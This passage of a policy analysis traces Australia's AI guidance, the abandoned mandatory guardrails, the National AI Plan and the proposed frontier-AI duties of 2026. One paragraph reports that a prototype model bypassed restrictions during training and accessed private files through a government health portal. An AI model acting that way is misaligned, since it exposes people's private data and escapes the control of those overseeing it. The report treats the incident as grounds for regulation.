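The detailed version has a single clause on labelling AI-generated content, which refers readers to a separate guide, *Being clear about AI-generated content*. That guide was still "forthcoming" when the guidance launched in October 2025. The crosswalk refers to four clauses on labelling, which suggests that an earlier draft covered it in more detail.

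The glossary explains the main techniques. A label is a direct notice that content comes from AI, such as an icon on an image, a spoken disclosure or a warning before a video. A watermark is information embedded in the content, whether visible or not. Stakeholders had asked for more advice on these methods, so a separate guide was a sensible, if late, response.

### What is known about uptake

No known study isolates the effect of the guidance. Researchers would need to follow similar organisations with and without it, or at least survey the same ones before and after the guidance was released in October 2025.

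The best earlier comparison is the 2025 Index, in which 33% of organisations said they had the voluntary standard in place about seven months after its release. The figure was 64% among "leading" organisations and 14% in the lowest-scoring group. Organisations that already took AI governance seriously were probably more likely to adopt the standard, so these figures don't show that it improved anyone's practices.

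There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition of the Index. Fifth Quadrant has instead published results from nearly 250 organisations that used its online self-assessment tool. They averaged 44 out of 100, and Fifth Quadrant argues that this fairly reflects organisations nationally because it is so close to the 2025 survey's 43.

Although the averages are similar, the self-assessment had larger shares of organisations in both the lowest category (31%, compared with 17% in the survey) and the highest (21%, compared with 12%). Organisations chose whether to take the self-assessment, and Fifth Quadrant doesn't separate answers given before the guidance came out from those given after.

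The results are more useful for showing which practices organisations neglect. While 53% had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, only 20% had robust processes for detecting problems after launch, such as declining performance, and 21% had a way for the public to seek a remedy if an AI system harmed them. The guidance recommends both practices, as the standard did.

Even less is known about the small businesses that the shorter version was meant to help. The National AI Centre's survey of small and medium-sized firms found that 43% were using AI between December 2025 and February 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of them knew about the six practices.

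## How is the guidance linked to the dropping of mandatory guardrails?

The government dropped the mandatory guardrails at about the time the National AI Centre published the guidance, but there is no good evidence that either decision caused the other. The purpose of the voluntary advice clearly changed, however. In 2024 the government presented the voluntary standard as preparation for binding rules, but it did not present the guidance that way.

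### What the government proposed in 2024

On 5 September 2024 the government opened a consultation on ten legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), covers two kinds of high-risk AI.

One kind depends on how people use the system. An organisation would have had to consider possible harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups and to society, and how severe and widespread that harm could be. The department proposed these broad principles instead of a fixed list of uses like the European Union's, because a list could catch low-risk systems by accident.

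Recruitment appears several times among the department's examples. The hypothetical hiring firm's tool would probably have been high-risk, and the firm would have had legal duties even though it only bought the software.

The other kind covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The department warned that it may be too late to prevent a harm from such a model by the time anyone can foresee it. It hadn't decided which models to include, but one option was to set a threshold for the number of calculations needed to train a model, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

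The department offered three ways to make the guardrails law:

- add them to existing laws, one area at a time
- pass a framework law and amend existing laws to work with it
- pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

The first nine mandatory guardrails matched the first nine in the voluntary standard. Only the tenth differed. In the voluntary standard it covered engaging stakeholders, while the mandatory version required conformity assessments, which are checks to demonstrate and certify that an organisation complies. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth called the two publications "closely-aligned" in *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*.

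This overlap had a practical purpose, as the department told businesses that adopting the voluntary standard would help them "start to develop practices required in a future regulatory environment". The department also concluded that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, after most submissions to an earlier consultation had argued that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

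### How the policy changed

The consultation lasted four weeks, and no bill followed. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024.

In May 2025, after a federal election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. Husic had launched the consultation and, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, had pushed for standalone AI legislation. The proposal lost a strong supporter in cabinet, although the change of minister didn't necessarily mean a change of policy.

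In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, called for a pause on the mandatory guardrails. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and worried that poorly designed rules would reduce the gain. It also argued that existing laws may already cover many AI harms, because harms such as discrimination and fraud predate AI.

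The commission wanted the government to finish reviewing those laws before adding to them. If the reviews found gaps, it wanted the government to try to fix them with rules that apply to any technology, and use AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission would have kept the guardrails for harms that the other measures couldn't address.

The National AI Centre published the guidance on 21 October. On 25 November the government announced an AI Safety Institute, and on 2 December it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025).

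### What the National AI Plan contains

The plan's chapter on regulation, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails. It describes established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks" and leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field.

Law firms were more direct. Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan* said the government had "officially abandoned" its intention to introduce the guardrails, and MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* reported that Australia would not mandate them. These readings are reasonable, since the government set out its whole approach to regulating AI and left out its own main proposal. But it also promised that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

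The law firm Maddocks saw more continuity, noting that the plan aligns with some of the approaches in the 2024 paper. This view has some support, because one of the paper's three options was to work through existing laws. But that option would have written the ten guardrails into those laws, and the plan contains no commitment to do so.

The main new body is the AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding. Its job is to test and monitor AI systems, study model capabilities and the harms people experience, and advise ministers and regulators. The plan doesn't give the institute power to fine companies or order them to change products, so enforcement stays with existing regulators.

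The plan's chapter on spreading AI's benefits lists the guidance among several kinds of practical support for businesses adopting AI. In the chapter on safety, the government describes the six practices as a way to "embed safety, transparency and ethical conduct into AI development and deployment". It also wanted later tools and resources to be based on them, which is roughly what happened with ai.gov.au.

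Neither passage presents the guidance as preparation for future law. This is the best documentary evidence that the role of voluntary advice had changed.

### Was the guidance part of the retreat?

The changes in the guidance and its timing could suggest a link to the dropping of mandatory guardrails. In 2024 a firm could work through the voluntary standard and cover nine of the ten proposed legal duties under the same headings. After October 2025 it needed the crosswalk, which contains errors, to do this. The centre also weakened the advice on acceptance criteria and independent audits, which would have been among the most useful parts for a regulator checking compliance. The plan came out six weeks after the guidance.

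The dates also support a more ordinary explanation, that the update was already planned. The centre started the rewrite in late 2024, months before Ayres became minister and before the Productivity Commission called for a pause. The government had already promised an update that covered developers. Adding developers brought the voluntary advice closer to the proposed law, which would have applied to them too.

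The mandatory guardrails and the guidance also involved some of the same people. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) lists Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute as a member of the expert group that led the work on the guardrails. His institute later helped write Foundations, which suggests that the centre did not want to discard the guardrails.

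The start date doesn't settle the question, because the centre could have changed direction during 2025. But the claim that it changed the structure to break the link with future law is inferred from timing and wording.

The rewrite most likely began as a routine update. By the time the centre finished it, the mandatory guardrails had stalled, so the centre had much less reason to keep a matching set of ten.

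### Are existing laws enough?

One argument for relying on existing laws is that they already cover a lot, including unlawful discrimination by an employer that uses hiring software. Existing regulators also know the industries they oversee, and a new AI law could duplicate rules they already enforce.

The government points to a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods and services. *Australia's AI Plan*, by the law firm Mallesons, notes that relying on existing laws also reduces the compliance burden on companies.

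Critics mainly reply that a legal right may be of little use to someone who can't find out what happened. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the government's own 2024 paper. In it, the department reported uncertainty about whether developers or deployers should be responsible for harm, and found few rules on how developers train their models. It also warned that people may struggle to prove their case without information about the system, and that some remedies are indirect or missing.

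With the hiring tool, for example, rejected applicants may never learn that the employer used AI. Discrimination law is mostly enforced after someone suspects a problem and complains. The mandatory guardrails would have required the employer to tell applicants about AI-enabled decisions and give them a way to challenge the result.

Lawyers and academics had raised similar concerns during the 2024 consultation. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) warned that existing rules might not adequately remedy some AI harms. The submission *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) agreed with the government that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

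Two of the academics behind that submission, Jake Goldenfein and Christine Parker, criticised the plan with Kimberlee Weatherall on the day of its release. They called the decision on guardrails "a major reversal", but accepted that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's primary goal (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025). Weatherall had served on the expert group behind the guardrails, so she knew the proposal well but was also defending work she had helped to produce.

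The weakest point in the government's case is that the plan never properly explains the reversal. In September 2024 the government considered the regulatory system unfit for the distinct risks of AI. Fifteen months later it described Australia's legal frameworks as "strong" and "largely technology-neutral". The plan lists reviews and reforms in areas such as privacy, health care and consumer law, which may close some of the gaps. But it doesn't show which of the problems identified in 2024 the government had solved.

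The Productivity Commission's position is easier to defend, because it makes sense to look for gaps in existing rules before writing new ones. But it depends on the government finishing the reviews and acting on the findings, and without a deadline the pause could easily become permanent.

Mallesons, MinterEllison and MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) all described the policy as "light touch", but Ayres rejected the label. The label fits the lack of AI-specific duties reasonably well, but it could mislead businesses into thinking they have few legal obligations. MinterEllison warned that organisations would still have to navigate a "complex regulatory patchwork".

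### The return of binding rules in 2026

The government returned to binding rules in July 2026, starting with infrastructure. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI", and the government set up an Office of AI in his department to design the standards and turn them into law.

The mandatory AI standards have little in common with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, despite the similar name. They mainly cover large data centres and the conditions for training AI in Australia. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use and meet requirements for water efficiency. The government has also promised strong copyright protection for Australian creators. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting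 it right* (2026) opened the government's consultation in September.

On 20 July ministers added five safety priorities. The Attorney-General's Department lists a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies build safety into their products and address potential harms. It also lists further privacy reform, work on AI safety in the workplace, and possible changes to consumer law, for example to address retailers that use surveillance to set prices. According to MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026), the fifth priority is a framework for automated decisions.

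A security breach then drew attention to the companies that build the most advanced models. In June a prototype OpenAI model had bypassed restrictions during training and accessed private files through a government health statistics portal. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day.

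The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On 10 November it announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which it defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. These duties are separate from the six practices in the guidance.

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists requirements for risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety and security frameworks. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

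None of this was law by early December. Mills (2026) expects legislation in early 2027, although the article's headline, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, suggests the obligations are already law. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation.

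| Measure | Main target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of automated decisions | Organisations covered by the Privacy Act | Law, in force from 10 December 2026 |
| Australian Standards for AI | Large data centres and AI training | Proposal, with consultation from September 2026 |
| Digital duty of care | AI companies | Legislation promised in July 2026 |
| Further privacy reform | Organisations that handle personal data | Consultation announced in July 2026 |
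| Consumer law changes | Risks such as surveillance pricing | Options under examination |
| Framework for automated decisions | Automated decision-making | Policy priority announced in July 2026 |
| Guide on AI in the workplace | Workplaces that use AI | Draft guide, November 2026 |
| Frontier AI duties and regulator | Developers of the most advanced models | Proposal, November 2026 |

### Do the new proposals bring back the guardrails?

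The November proposal would bring back part of the 2024 plan. It is close to the plan's idea of regulating the most capable general-purpose models regardless of use, and its independent evaluation partly resembles the conformity assessments in the tenth mandatory guardrail. It would also make some of the guidance's advice compulsory for frontier companies, such as conducting safety evaluations and reporting serious incidents.

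The November proposal would not bring back duties based on high-risk uses. A bank that uses AI to assess home loans, or an employer that uses it to reject job applicants, isn't a frontier developer and so would have no new duties. Its supplier might, if the supplier itself built one of the most advanced models.

The legal framework for automated decisions could come closer to the mandatory guardrails, because hiring and lending are obvious examples of such decisions. That largely depends on whether it applies to private businesses. In the National AI Plan, the government's work on the framework concerned its own agencies.

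The *Australian AI Update* from the law firm White & Case argued that the July announcements reversed the trend towards voluntary rules and showed that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation. That fairly describes the government's plans for data centres and, since November, for frontier developers. For most organisations that only use AI, the government's AI-specific advice remains voluntary.
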